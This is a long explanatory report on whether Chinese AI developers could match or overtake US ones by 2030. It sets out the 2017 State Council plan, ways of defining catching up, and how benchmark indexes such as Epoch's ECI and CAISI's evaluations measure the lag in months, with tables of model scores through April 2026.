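# Could China catch up with the United States in AI by 2030?

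## What would it mean for China to catch up by 2030?

Companies in the United States and China build most of the world's strongest artificial intelligence (AI) models, the trained programs behind chatbots, coding assistants and software agents. In 2017 the Chinese government set a goal of reaching a world-leading level in AI by 2030, and forecasters disagree about whether China will succeed. They disagree on some of the evidence, but much of the disagreement is over what "catching up" means. It can mean building the best model in the world, building models good enough for most of the work people want done, or using AI more widely than anyone else. A country can do any one of these without the others.

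### The 2017 plan

The 2030 date comes from the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which China's cabinet, the State Council, completed on 8 July 2017 and published on 20 July. The table condenses the wording of its three stages from the English translation by Creemers, Webster and colleagues (2017), *Full Translation*.

| Deadline | Goal | Core AI industry | Related industries |
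|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Technology and applications in step with advanced levels abroad | over 150 billion yuan | over 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in basic theory; some technologies and applications at a world-leading level | over 400 billion yuan | over 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | Theories, technologies and applications at world-leading levels; China the world's primary AI innovation centre | over 1 trillion yuan | over 10 trillion yuan |

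The 2030 goal sounds stronger in some translations than in others. The State Council's own English summary, *China issues guideline on artificial intelligence development* (2017), gives the aim as only "a global innovation center", while AP's *China announces goal of AI leadership by 2030* has "leading world center". The Chinese original, the State Council's *国务院关于印发新一代人工智能发展规划的通知* (2017), allows these readings because Chinese has no articles and the adjective 主要 (*zhuyao*) can mean "main" or "major". In the original, theory, technology and applications should also reach a world-leading level "overall" (总体, *zongti*), a qualifier that the full translation omits. China Justice Observer, a legal information site, translates it as "generally" in *新一代人工智能发展规划* (2017). On that reading, a weakness in one field, such as chips, would not by itself mean failure.

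The 2030 goal also does not mention the United States, and two countries could both be at a world-leading level. But the State Council also wrote of gaining a first-mover advantage and occupying the "commanding heights" of AI technology, which suggests it would not be content with second place. Foreign readers have interpreted the goal both ways. The subheading of Scientific American's 2019 article *Will China Overtake the U.S. in Artificial Intelligence Research?* describes China as seeking a "dominant" AI industry by 2030, while Jeffrey Ding, an Oxford researcher quoted in the article, spoke only of China wanting to match the United States.

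The plan was also probably never a goal that China could simply meet or miss. Rogier Creemers, one of the translators, argued in Creemers, Triolo and colleagues (2017), *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*, that it was a long wish list, unlike the Moon landing, which had a clear goal. He said the State Council included some phrases mainly to keep rival ministries happy. MacroPolo, a think tank on China's economy, interpreted the headline goal as a signal to mayors, university presidents and other local officials that they would be rewarded for promoting AI.

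Two of the other translators, Paul Triolo and Graham Webster, doubted that any one country could lead in AI generally, since many applications depend on data from one language or place. They gave the example of a Chinese company that has the best language software for Chinese users but might have nothing to sell elsewhere. That objection is weaker now because a single large language model can work in many languages.

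The State Council wrote its plan more than five years before ChatGPT. The breakthroughs it listed for 2030 are in brain-inspired, autonomous, hybrid and swarm intelligence, and do not include large language models. Judging whether China had met the plan's goals would therefore not settle who has the best models. Recorded Future, a security research firm, interprets the ambition in *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025) as covering model performance, broader innovation and widespread adoption. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, Chan (2026) argued that Chinese policymakers want a general-purpose technology for factories, hospitals, schools and government offices, rather than artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of what people can do). Some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba,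 do talk about general intelligence. Chinese officials and many participants in the American debate may have different goals in mind.

### Models, benchmarks, compute and chips

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models in existence at a given time. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) lists other definitions, some based on danger to public safety and others on the amount of computing used in training, and some people dismiss the whole idea as hype. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines the frontier by capability, with no fixed computing threshold and a boundary that moves over time. That definition is the useful one here. Under it, a Chinese model that beats every US model of 2026 will not be a frontier model in 2030 if the US models of 2030 are much better.

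Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with rules for scoring the answers. LiveBench, for example, scores models on questions, puzzles and tasks (The Straits Times, *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*). Any single benchmark tests a narrow range of abilities, and developers can tune a model to do well on it. The research group Epoch AI therefore combines results from many benchmarks into one overall scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

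Compute is processing power, which for AI mostly means large numbers of specialised chips in data centres. Developers need it to train models, to run experiments on how to train better ones, and to answer users' requests once a model is on sale. A country short of compute has to ration it among these uses.

Training sets a model's parameters, or weights, the huge set of numbers that determine how it responds. The developer of an open-weight model publishes those numbers, so anyone with suitable hardware can download, adapt and run the model. A closed model stays on its owner's computers, and customers pay for access. Chan notes that many Chinese developers publish their weights, while most of the top American models are closed. This matters for what "catching up" means because open weights let a country use AI it did not build.

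Export controls are US rules that limit China's access to advanced chips and the tools for making them. As Chan recounts, the first Trump administration stopped the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC from making chips for the Chinese company Huawei. It also blocked the Dutch company ASML from selling China its extreme ultraviolet machines, which print the finest circuit patterns. The Biden administration added broader limits on AI chips and chipmaking tools in October 2022 and again in 2023.

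### The developers

In the United States, OpenAI makes the GPT models and ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude, and Google DeepMind makes Gemini and a smaller open-weight family, Gemma. All three keep their strongest models closed. Meta built the open-weight Llama models, once the standard choice for developers who wanted weights they could download.

DeepSeek is the Chinese AI company best known abroad. In January 2025 it released R1, an open-weight model that works through a problem in steps before answering. According to Recorded Future, the shock cut the market value of the US chip designer Nvidia by $593 billion the following week. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, makes the Qwen models, which Chan says have overtaken Llama in popularity. ByteDance, which created TikTok, runs the chatbot Doubao, and Tencent, which owns the messaging service WeChat, offers a free chatbot. Among the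 start-ups, Moonshot AI makes the Kimi models, Zhipu AI (Z.ai abroad) makes GLM, and MiniMax makes the MiniMax models. Recorded Future traces all three to staff and graduates of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Huawei also builds models, but its larger role is as China's main designer of AI chips.

### Outcomes and how to test them

People who argue about the "AI race" often mean different races. *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, by Kahl and Mitre, lists five between the United States and China: a race to innovate, a race to bring AI into national security, a race to bring it into the economy, a race to supply the world's AI infrastructure, and a race to the bottom on safety that both countries should avoid. In *Will China win the AI race?* (Starrs and Slabaugh, 2025), two academics gave opposite answers. Greg Slabaugh said yes, citing China's share of authors at a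 computer vision conference, its state funding and its output of science PhDs. Sean Starrs said no, citing the market value of US firms and their compute. Because they used different measures, they could agree on all of these facts and still disagree about whether China will win.

Most of those facts concern inputs. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* distinguishes the inputs to AI progress (talent, electricity, data), the capability of the models, and what happens when people use them. Plentiful electricity may help a country catch up, but a country can have it and still be behind, so the tests below leave inputs out.

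To compare the two countries at the frontier, an independent body could score the best model outsiders can run from each country every month of 2030, using an index that combines many benchmarks. A model would be "clearly ahead" if its lead were larger than the index's margin of error, and the two would be "level" if the difference fell within it.

Frontier displacement means that Chinese developers overtake US developers and stay ahead. To meet this standard, the best Chinese model must be clearly ahead in all twelve readings. Leading for one month is not enough, since a new release can top the table for a few weeks until a rival releases its next model. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on verifying limits to AI development, formally defines keeping a lead as F(t) > F_B(t) at every moment up to a fixed end point, where F(t) is the leader's capability at time t and F_B(t) is the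 follower's. Displacement requires China to meet that condition as the leader for the whole of 2030.

Frontier parity means the best Chinese and American models are about equal, or the lead alternates between the two countries. China reaches parity if its best model is clearly ahead in at least one reading or level in at least three, and it does not meet the standard for displacement.

China would be a close second if its best model were never clearly ahead of the best US model, were level with it in at most two readings, and were no more than twelve months behind in December 2030. If it were more than twelve months behind then, China would be a distant second. Recorded Future uses "close second" more loosely, for an industry whose models might outperform US ones at times. In this report, a clear lead of that kind would count as parity.

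"Months behind" can be measured in two ways. The backward-looking lag is how long ago the frontier had the capability that the follower has now. The forward-looking lag is how long the follower will need to reach today's frontier. *Agreements Have a Clock* calls this catch-up time and defines it as the number of months the leader could halt and still be ahead. The two lags can differ a lot when the pace of progress changes. The test uses the backward-looking lag because anyone can calculate it from dated scores in December 2030, without waiting to see what happens next.

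Useful performance is how well a model does the work people want done, at a price they will pay. Testing it would require choosing a few hundred ordinary jobs in advance, such as checking invoices, answering customer complaints or repairing faulty code, and setting a maximum cost per job. Professionals would then grade the results without knowing which model produced them. By this measure, China would have caught up if the best Chinese model within that limit completed at least as many jobs acceptably as the best US model within it.

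Adoption, meaning how widely people, firms and governments use AI, is the hardest to measure. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that surveys comparing the two countries contradict one another, depending on their criteria. A fair test would ask comparable samples in both countries the same questions in 2030, with the wording settled beforehand. China would pass if the share of its firms using AI every week was at least as large as the American share.

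Some people instead measure catching up by use abroad. Kahl and Mitre quote David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, as saying that the United States wins if 80 percent of the world uses the American "tech stack" and loses if 80 percent uses Chinese technology. His rule doesn't cover anything in between, and it is unclear how to count a firm in Brazil that runs a Chinese open-weight model on Nvidia chips in an American company's data centre. Users are also hard to count. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) suggests that companies disclose their use of Chinese open models selectively, so the visible figures are probably too low.

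The cut-offs in these tests (twelve months, three readings, weekly use) are judgement calls. Someone else could reasonably choose six months or daily use, as long as they choose before the results come in.

Whether a country has caught up can depend on the definition, as a hypothetical case shows. In December 2030, country A's best model scores 200 on the index and country B's scores 190, with a margin of error of 3. A's models have been clearly ahead all year, and A first reached 190 in April, so B is eight months behind. B counts as a close second, but it has not reached parity or displaced A.

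Suppose both countries are now given 500 office jobs and a budget of one dollar per job. A's flagship costs four dollars a job, so A has to use a cheaper model, which completes 440 jobs acceptably. B's flagship fits the budget and completes 452. B passes the test of useful performance because office jobs such as checking an invoice need far less ability than either flagship has, so the extra ability of A's flagship doesn't help. On a set of unsolved research problems, however, A's flagship might solve 30 and B's four.

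In the survey, 55 percent of A's firms use AI every week, but only 40 percent of B's do, because most of B's firms still keep their records on paper. B fails on adoption even though it has the cheaper model for the job. Suppose B's government then pays to digitise those records, and the share rises to 70 percent as firms download an open-weight model from a developer in A. B now passes the adoption test, but its own developers are as far behind as before.

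## How is the gap between US and Chinese models measured?

The simplest way to measure the gap is to run two models on the same benchmark and subtract one score from the other. But a gap in percentage points can shrink while the follower falls further behind in time. Suppose the leader scores 60% and the follower 40%, a score the leader first reached three months earlier. Two years later, the leader scores 96% and the follower 90%, a score the leader passed ten months earlier. The gap has shrunk from 20 points to 6 even though the lag has grown from three months to ten, because the leader has few questions left to get right and months of real progress add only a few points.

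The gap in points can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. A follower that is always five months behind a leader gaining two points a month trails by 10 points. If both speed up to four points a month, the gap doubles to 20 points.

The gap in months also depends on whether the lag is backward-looking or forward-looking. If the US is 6 points ahead and has been gaining a point a month, it had China's current score six months ago, so the backward-looking lag is six months. But if China gains only half a point a month from now on, it will need twelve months to reach today's US score, which is the forward-looking lag.

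Most published figures measure how long ago US models reached the level Chinese models have now, but *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) also estimated how long Chinese models will take to match a leading US model. It put Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, four to five months behind on the ECI, but projected that Chinese models would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview about eleven months after its April launch.

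### Item response theory

Measuring the lag between US and Chinese models requires a score that is comparable across many benchmarks and several years. The scores that analysts cite most in this debate come from Epoch AI, which publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body within the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Both scores build on item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. Applied to AI, it treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions.

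Each model has an ability θ (theta) and each task a difficulty δ (delta), both on the same scale. The probability that the model solves the task is

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty has a 50% chance of success. One unit of extra ability raises that to 73%, and two units raise it to 88%. The odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, are e^(θ − δ), where θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. If one model's ability is higher than another's by d, its odds are e^d times as high on every task, so a single number can describe the gap between them.

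The evaluator estimates θ and δ from a table with a row for each model, a column for each task, and a 1 or 0 for each success or failure. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties whose predicted probabilities best fit the table. A task that only strong models solve gets a high difficulty, and a model that solves such tasks gets a high ability. The models don't all have to take the same tests, as long as the tests overlap enough to link them. The predictions depend only on the differences between θ and δ, so adding 5 to every θ and every δ changes none of them. The evaluator can choose any convenient zero and unit, and CAISI chose a scale on which an extra 400 points of ability multiplies the odds of success by ten.

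Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind the ECI. They used a model's average score on a whole benchmark instead of its result on each question:

score = σ(α(C − D)).

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, meaning the capability a model needs to score 50% on it. The slope α measures how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability. Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, leaving out any model with results on three or fewer. They set the scale by fixing the WinoGrande benchmark at a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. For the public index, Epoch AI rescales the results so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 has 150.

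Using averages let Epoch include many benchmarks that have no published question-by-question results, but it also made the weights somewhat arbitrary. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence. CAISI runs its own tests, so it has the individual results, but it sets the weights by hand.

Both methods also reduce a model's abilities to one number. This works fairly well, since the formula of Ho and colleagues accounted for about 81% of the variation on average on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. But they found that Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images. A country whose developers concentrate on coding could be two months behind in coding and ten months behind in something else, and the index would give a figure in between.

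### From points to months

CAISI uses trend lines to convert the gap in scores into a lag in months, as its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) explains. For each country, CAISI takes every model that beat all earlier models from that country, starting with the release of OpenAI's o1, when frontier models began to reason in steps before answering. It fits a straight line through each country's scores by least squares. The lag is the horizontal distance between the two lines. If the US line rises by k points a month and China is g points below it, the lag is g/k months.

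Epoch AI measures the gap in days. For each date, it takes the best Chinese score and counts the days since the leading US model last scored no higher, treating scores within one index point as equal.

The two rules can give quite different answers from the same scores. On 7 April 2026 Z.ai released GLM-5.1, which scored 149.9 on the version of the index that Epoch AI published in May. The best US model at the time, GPT-5.4 Pro, scored 157.7. GLM-5.1 was about level with GPT-5 (150.0), which OpenAI had released exactly eight months earlier. But no US model clearly improved on GPT-5 until Google released Gemini 3 Pro (153.5) on 18 November 2025. Epoch's rule counts back only to that date, which gives a lag of less than five months.

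A third way to estimate the lag is to use a trend line. Ho and colleagues found that frontier models gained 0.55 units a year on their raw scale, or roughly 13 index points. At that rate, a gap of 7.8 points equals about seven months. So the lag was five, seven or eight months, depending only on the method used. The scores are also uncertain. Epoch's range for GLM-5.1 was 147.6 to 157.1.

The two best-known estimates of the gap from spring 2026 seem to conflict. Epoch reported that open-weight models had been four months behind closed ones on average since January, while CAISI put DeepSeek's new model eight months behind. Some of the difference probably comes from how each measured the gap. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* favors fitted lines because they also show whether the gap is growing, but notes that a line can hide a sudden change of pace.

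### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

In April 2026, DeepSeek released a preview of V4 Pro, an open-weight model with 1.6 trillion parameters. CAISI (2026) tested it that month and published the results on 1 May. It ran the model on its own cloud servers with DeepSeek's recommended settings and the longest reasoning mode. CAISI checked its setup by reproducing DeepSeek's own result on one benchmark, GPQA-Diamond.

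The table gives the percentage of tasks each model solved. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 were flagship models, and GPT-5.4 mini was a small, cheap one.

| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 (estimated) |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
| Software | PortBench | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
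| Science | FrontierScience | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | 79 | 63 | no result | 46 |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99 | 94 | 92 | 96 |
| **Overall** | **Fitted score** | **1260 ± 28** | **999 ± 27** | **749 ± 46** | **800 ± 28** |

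Two of the nine benchmarks, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, were held out, meaning that developers could not have trained on the tasks. In PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private, a model must rewrite a command-line program in a different programming language. ARC-AGI-2 consists of abstract puzzles, and its organisers have shown this set to only a few outside parties. The other seven benchmarks include CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of 285 difficult hacking challenges, as well as repairs to real open-source software, graduate-level science questions and problems based on high-school mathematics competitions.

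CAISI fitted the overall scores to results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks, including older tests that the table leaves out. It weighted the five domains equally, and the benchmarks within each domain equally. It concluded that V4 Pro was the most capable Chinese model it had tested, about level with GPT-5 and therefore about eight months behind the US frontier.

GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 Pro scored 800, a gap of 460 points. Every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so GPT-5.5's odds on a given task were 10^(460/400), or about 14 times V4 Pro's. (CAISI's V4 report uses a rounder conversion, a factor of three for every 200 points, which gives 12.5.) If GPT-5.5 solves a task 90% of the time, its odds are 9 to 1. V4 Pro's odds are then 9/14, or 0.64 to 1, which is a 39% chance. The next table applies the same factor to tasks of other difficulties.

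| GPT-5.5 solves | V4 Pro solves | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 88% | 11 |
| 90% | 39% | 51 |
| 50% | 7% | 43 |
| 10% | 0.8% | 9 |

The ability gap is the same in every row, but it looks small on very easy and very hard tasks. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the factor could be from about 11 to 18, and V4 Pro's chance of success on the 90% task could be from 34% to 45%.

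The factor of 14 in the odds applies to single tasks, not to a benchmark's average. If GPT-5.5 solves three tasks 99%, 50% and 1% of the time, its average is 50%. With odds 14 times lower on each task, V4 Pro would average 31%, and the odds ratio between the two averages is only about 2. Most benchmarks mix easy and hard tasks like this, which is why even the widest gaps in CAISI's results, such as 71% against 32%, look smaller than a factor of 14.

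### Why DeepSeek's benchmarks suggested two months

CAISI wrote that, judging by the benchmarks in DeepSeek's technical report, V4 Pro was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. That report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), puts the model slightly below GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on reasoning benchmarks and estimates a longer lag of three to six months. In DeepSeek's internal tests of agent work, where a model uses tools to carry out a multi-step task, V4 Pro approached the level of Opus 4.5, which was then five months old.

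The difference seems to come mainly from which benchmarks each side used, rather than from false reporting. DeepSeek's report did not include ARC-AGI-2's semi-private set, PortBench or CTF-Archive-Diamond. V4 Pro was on average 35 percentage points behind GPT-5.5 on those three benchmarks and 4 points behind on the other six.

SPAR (2026) compared 194 pairs of self-reported and independent results and found that the developers' figures were 5 percentage points higher on average. But the bias was about the same for US and Chinese developers, so it cannot explain much of a gap between them. CAISI committed to its list of benchmarks in advance, which protects against choosing tests that make a Chinese model look bad but doesn't guarantee that the list was the right one.

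### Do three benchmarks decide the result?

The most detailed criticism came two weeks later in *Latest open artifacts (#21)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026), an issue of a newsletter that follows open-weight models. It attributed V4 Pro's low score to the same three benchmarks. CAISI had run only part of CTF-Archive-Diamond on V4 Pro and estimated the rest with the fitted model, nobody outside CAISI can inspect PortBench, and CAISI scored ARC-AGI-2 by a different rule from the public leaderboard. Florian Brand, who wrote most of the criticism, preferred the ECI, on which he saw a gap of three to seven months since DeepSeek released R1.

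CAISI's numbers support Brand on the main point. The main table has nine benchmarks, including one for hacking, one for abstract reasoning, and two for software, one of which is PortBench. If the fit had used only these nine, the hacking benchmark, the abstract reasoning benchmark and PortBench would have carried half the total weight. On the other six, V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on four and lost on two. An evaluator who used only those six might well have put V4 Pro level with Opus 4.6, less than three months behind.

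But it makes sense for the three to count so much, because the other benchmarks are close to saturated, especially in mathematics, where V4 Pro scored 96% or 97% and GPT-5.5 between 96% and 100%. PUMaC 2024 has only 55 problems, so one problem is worth almost two points. Near the ceiling, a large difference in ability barely changes the score. In item response theory, the information that a task gives about a model's ability is p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the model solves it. A task that the model solves half the time therefore gives more information than eight tasks that it solves 97% of the time.

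*A benchmark is a sensor* describes a trade-off in test design. A test with a thousand questions of similar difficulty is precise, but only for models near that level. Spreading those questions across a wider range of difficulty covers more models but leaves fewer questions, and so more noise, at each level. Most of CAISI's older tests were designed for models weaker than GPT-5.5, so the three benchmarks are probably the best evidence in the set about the frontier, though three is a small number.

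The estimated hacking score, which was a fifth of the total, is harder to defend. It comes from the same statistical model that produces the overall score, so it is reliable only if that model fits. CAISI's July assessment of GLM-5.2 again gave V4 Pro's hacking score as an estimate.

The fitting method may also make the scores less reliable. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) simulated 18,000 test conditions based on six widely used benchmarks. Exam boards usually have far more test-takers than questions, while AI evaluators have few models and thousands of tasks. The paper found that traditional fitting tools could become unworkable on large benchmarks, and that faster ones could rank models unreliably when there were few models or their abilities were unevenly spread. CAISI had 35 models. Noise could not easily produce a 460-point gap,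 but a 50-point difference, such as that between V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini, may not mean much.

### Choice of weights

The measured lag can change by months depending on which benchmarks are used. Agent tasks and short coding problems have 58% of the weight in the index published by the testing company Artificial Analysis, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. Kimi K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on that index and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the ECI. The article treats the first as a measure of everyday usefulness and the second as a measure of general ability. SPAR found that the measured gap varied nearly fivefold depending on the metric.

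CAISI has also changed the benchmarks it reports. Its July assessment put GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2, about six months behind, but the published results no longer included ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 Pro had done badly. GLM-5.2 may have been closer to the frontier than V4 Pro, but dropping that benchmark could also have narrowed the gap, so the two models' lags are not strictly comparable. In hacking, where V4 Pro had been weak, CAISI found GLM-5.2 about level with Opus 4.6, only four months behind.

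### Public and private benchmarks

Anyone can download the questions in a public benchmark, so a developer may accidentally leave them in the training data or deliberately train on very similar tasks. Either way, the model's score rises faster than its ability. If Chinese developers do this more than American ones, public benchmarks will make the gap look too small. Epoch AI warns that there is some evidence of this for open-weight models, and that the ECI may therefore understate how far they trail closed ones. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, also thinks that the leading Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmarks, because they want to seem close behind the best closed models. But he calls it naive to attribute their results to overfitting alone.

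In 2026 researchers compared open-weight and closed models on 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private. They set score thresholds on each benchmark, usually 5 percentage points apart, and measured the time between the first closed model crossing a threshold and the first open-weight model crossing it. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds in September 2024 that DeepSeek's R1 crossed in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. From about 110 such pairs, they estimated that open-weight models were four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones. From July 2024 onwards, they got nearly the same results when they counted only Chinese open-weight models.

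This fits CAISI's eight months fairly well, but several of the study's weaknesses would exaggerate the gap on private benchmarks. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, whose versions can be slightly faulty. OpenAI had some access to FrontierMath, a private mathematics benchmark, which could have helped a closed model. Every benchmark in the "reasoning" category was also private, and open-weight models might be worse at reasoning puzzles whether or not the questions are secret.

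In CAISI's tests, V4 Pro was far behind on PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, which are held out, but it was even further behind on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which CAISI describes as public. Training on leaked questions can't fully explain that larger gap. The best US models may be better at something all three tests require, such as continuing to work through an unfamiliar problem.

### Getting the best out of a model

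A benchmark score also depends on the software around the model, the wording of the instructions and how much text the model may produce. CAISI ran every model in the same simple agent program, with the same token budgets (a token is a short piece of text). It acknowledged that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably for these reasons.

Brand thought that both CAISI and Epoch underestimate models by testing them this way. Developers train their models to work inside fuller programs such as Anthropic's Claude Code, and he wanted evaluators to test each model with the program and instructions that suit it. For example, he noted that benchmarks with simple setups implied that models couldn't yet port applications to another programming language, although Bun, a programming tool, had already moved from Zig to Rust in a million-line change.

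CAISI's published work addresses only part of this. Testing every model with the same setup is fair in one sense, and V4 Pro did get its developer's recommended settings. In July CAISI also ran the mathematics benchmarks with Z.ai's own prompt. Scores were 5 to 10% lower without that prompt, which is more than the gap between V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 on any of the three mathematics tests. For a new hacking benchmark, CAISI tuned its agent program to match the official version, but it kept its simple agent program for PortBench and SWE-Bench Verified.

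It isn't clear whether US or Chinese models would gain more from better setups. US models might, because US companies have spent heavily on programs like Claude Code. Brand believes the true performance of open-weight models is near that of closed ones, while his co-author Nathan Lambert thinks closed models are further ahead.

### Models that outsiders cannot test

Public indexes date a capability from a model's release, although the company's staff may have been using the model for some time. Anthropic's employees had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it on 7 April. Even then, Epoch had no ECI score for it, so others estimated one of about 161 from Anthropic's own figures. CAISI did include the model in its July assessment, where it scored 80% on PortBench against 42% for GLM-5.2.

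An unreleased US model raises the level that China has to reach, so it lengthens the forward-looking lag. It changes the backward-looking lag only if it, or an earlier unreleased model, passed China's current level before any public US model did. Chinese companies also use models internally before releasing them, so the net effect depends on which side waits longer. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* suggests that US developers wait perhaps a month longer because they test more thoroughly for safety. It also suggested in July that OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back their strongest models because the rules on releasing them were uncertain. If so, the gap between public models could narrow for a few months without any change in the real gap.

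## How has the gap moved since 2023?

Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier of its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from 2023 to the end of 2025 came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, and the gap stayed between four and 14 months.

Chinese developers were much further behind in 2023 than they have been since early 2025. Since then the lag has mostly been between three and eight months. It shrinks when a Chinese company releases a strong model and grows when a US company does. It probably grew in the autumn of 2026.

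### From GPT-4 to DeepSeek-R1

Arena is one of the few measures that go back to March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. The website shows users two anonymous answers to the same question, asks which they prefer, and converts the votes into ratings. In May 2023, GPT-4 had more than 1,300 points and the best Chinese model had fewer than 1,000, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), as reported by Rogelberg (2026) in *China has ‘nearly erased’ America’s lead in AI*. With a lead of 300 points, GPT-4 would be expected to win about 85% of the votes between the two.

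*How far behind is open-source AI?*, a web page that applies the June 2026 version of Artificial Analysis's index to older models, gives a rough idea of what happened next. It puts the widest gap between open-weight and closed models at 9.8 months, when DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024. V3 was about level with Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024. The index is less reliable for early models because they score close to zero on its 2026 tests. The page leaves out one small model from early 2024 because the index ranked it above clearly stronger models.

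R1 followed on 20 January 2025, less than a month after V3. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes it as rivalling OpenAI's o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) says R1 upended stock markets by showing that Chinese models could challenge the US lead. But R1 never took the lead. It scored 139.3 on the ECI as the index stood in December 2025. OpenAI's o3-mini, a small reasoning model released eleven days after R1, scored 141.0. That difference is within the margin of error, but the full-size o3, released in April, scored 146.8, more than seven points above R1.

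Qian argued in December 2026 that many Americans were in some ways still living in the "DeepSeek shock", even though evaluations over the past year had consistently found Chinese models behind. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) went further in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, writing that nobody did any economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1. That is surely an exaggeration, but CAISI's later tests suggest that R1 was weak at practical tasks, as it fixed only a quarter of the real software faults in SWE-Bench Verified.

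### Chinese models in the rest of 2025

CAISI, part of the US commerce department, published its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models on 30 September 2025. CAISI compared three of them with four US models on 19 benchmarks and found the largest gaps in software engineering and hacking, where the best US model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, described DeepSeek as "trailing far behind".

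In December CAISI added Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, which it judged the most capable Chinese model at its release in November. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model solved on seven of the benchmarks.

| Domain | Benchmark | DeepSeek R1 (Jan 2025) | DeepSeek V3.1 (Aug 2025) | Kimi K2 Thinking (Nov 2025) | GPT-5 (Aug 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | CVE-Bench | 26.7 | 36.7 | 50.5 | 65.6 |
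| Hacking | Cybench | 16.7 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 73.5 |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 25.4 | 54.8 | 56.2 | 63.0 |
| Science | GPQA | 72.6 | 79.3 | 83.8 | 86.9 |
| Knowledge | MMLU-Pro | 87.5 | 89.0 | 89.3 | 89.8 |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 58.3 | 77.6 | 84.3 | 91.9 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 75.0 | 86.2 | 93.1 | 91.8 |

Lutnick's description fits Cybench, where V3.1 solved 40% of the tasks and GPT-5 more than 73%, but not MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge on which the two were less than a point apart. In the table, the best Chinese score on software repairs more than doubled between January and November. Most of that gain came before V3.1, though, and CAISI called Kimi K2 Thinking only a modest improvement on V3.1. Kimi K2 Thinking still trailed GPT-5, which was three months older, on six of the seven tests.

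The ECI also shows Chinese progress slowing in late 2025. The next table uses Epoch AI's May 2026 version of the index and pairs each Chinese model with a leading US model of the time.

| Chinese release | ECI | Leading US model | ECI | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, updated (May 2025) | 142.2 | o3 | 147.3 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking (July 2025) | 145.8 | Grok 4 | 147.4 | 1.6 |
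| DeepSeek-V3.2 (December 2025) | 146.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.5 | 7.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | 148.2 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 154.2 | 6.0 |
| GLM-5.1 (7 April 2026) | 149.9 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 157.7 | 7.8 |
| Kimi K2.6 (20 April 2026) | 151.6 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 157.7 | 6.1 |

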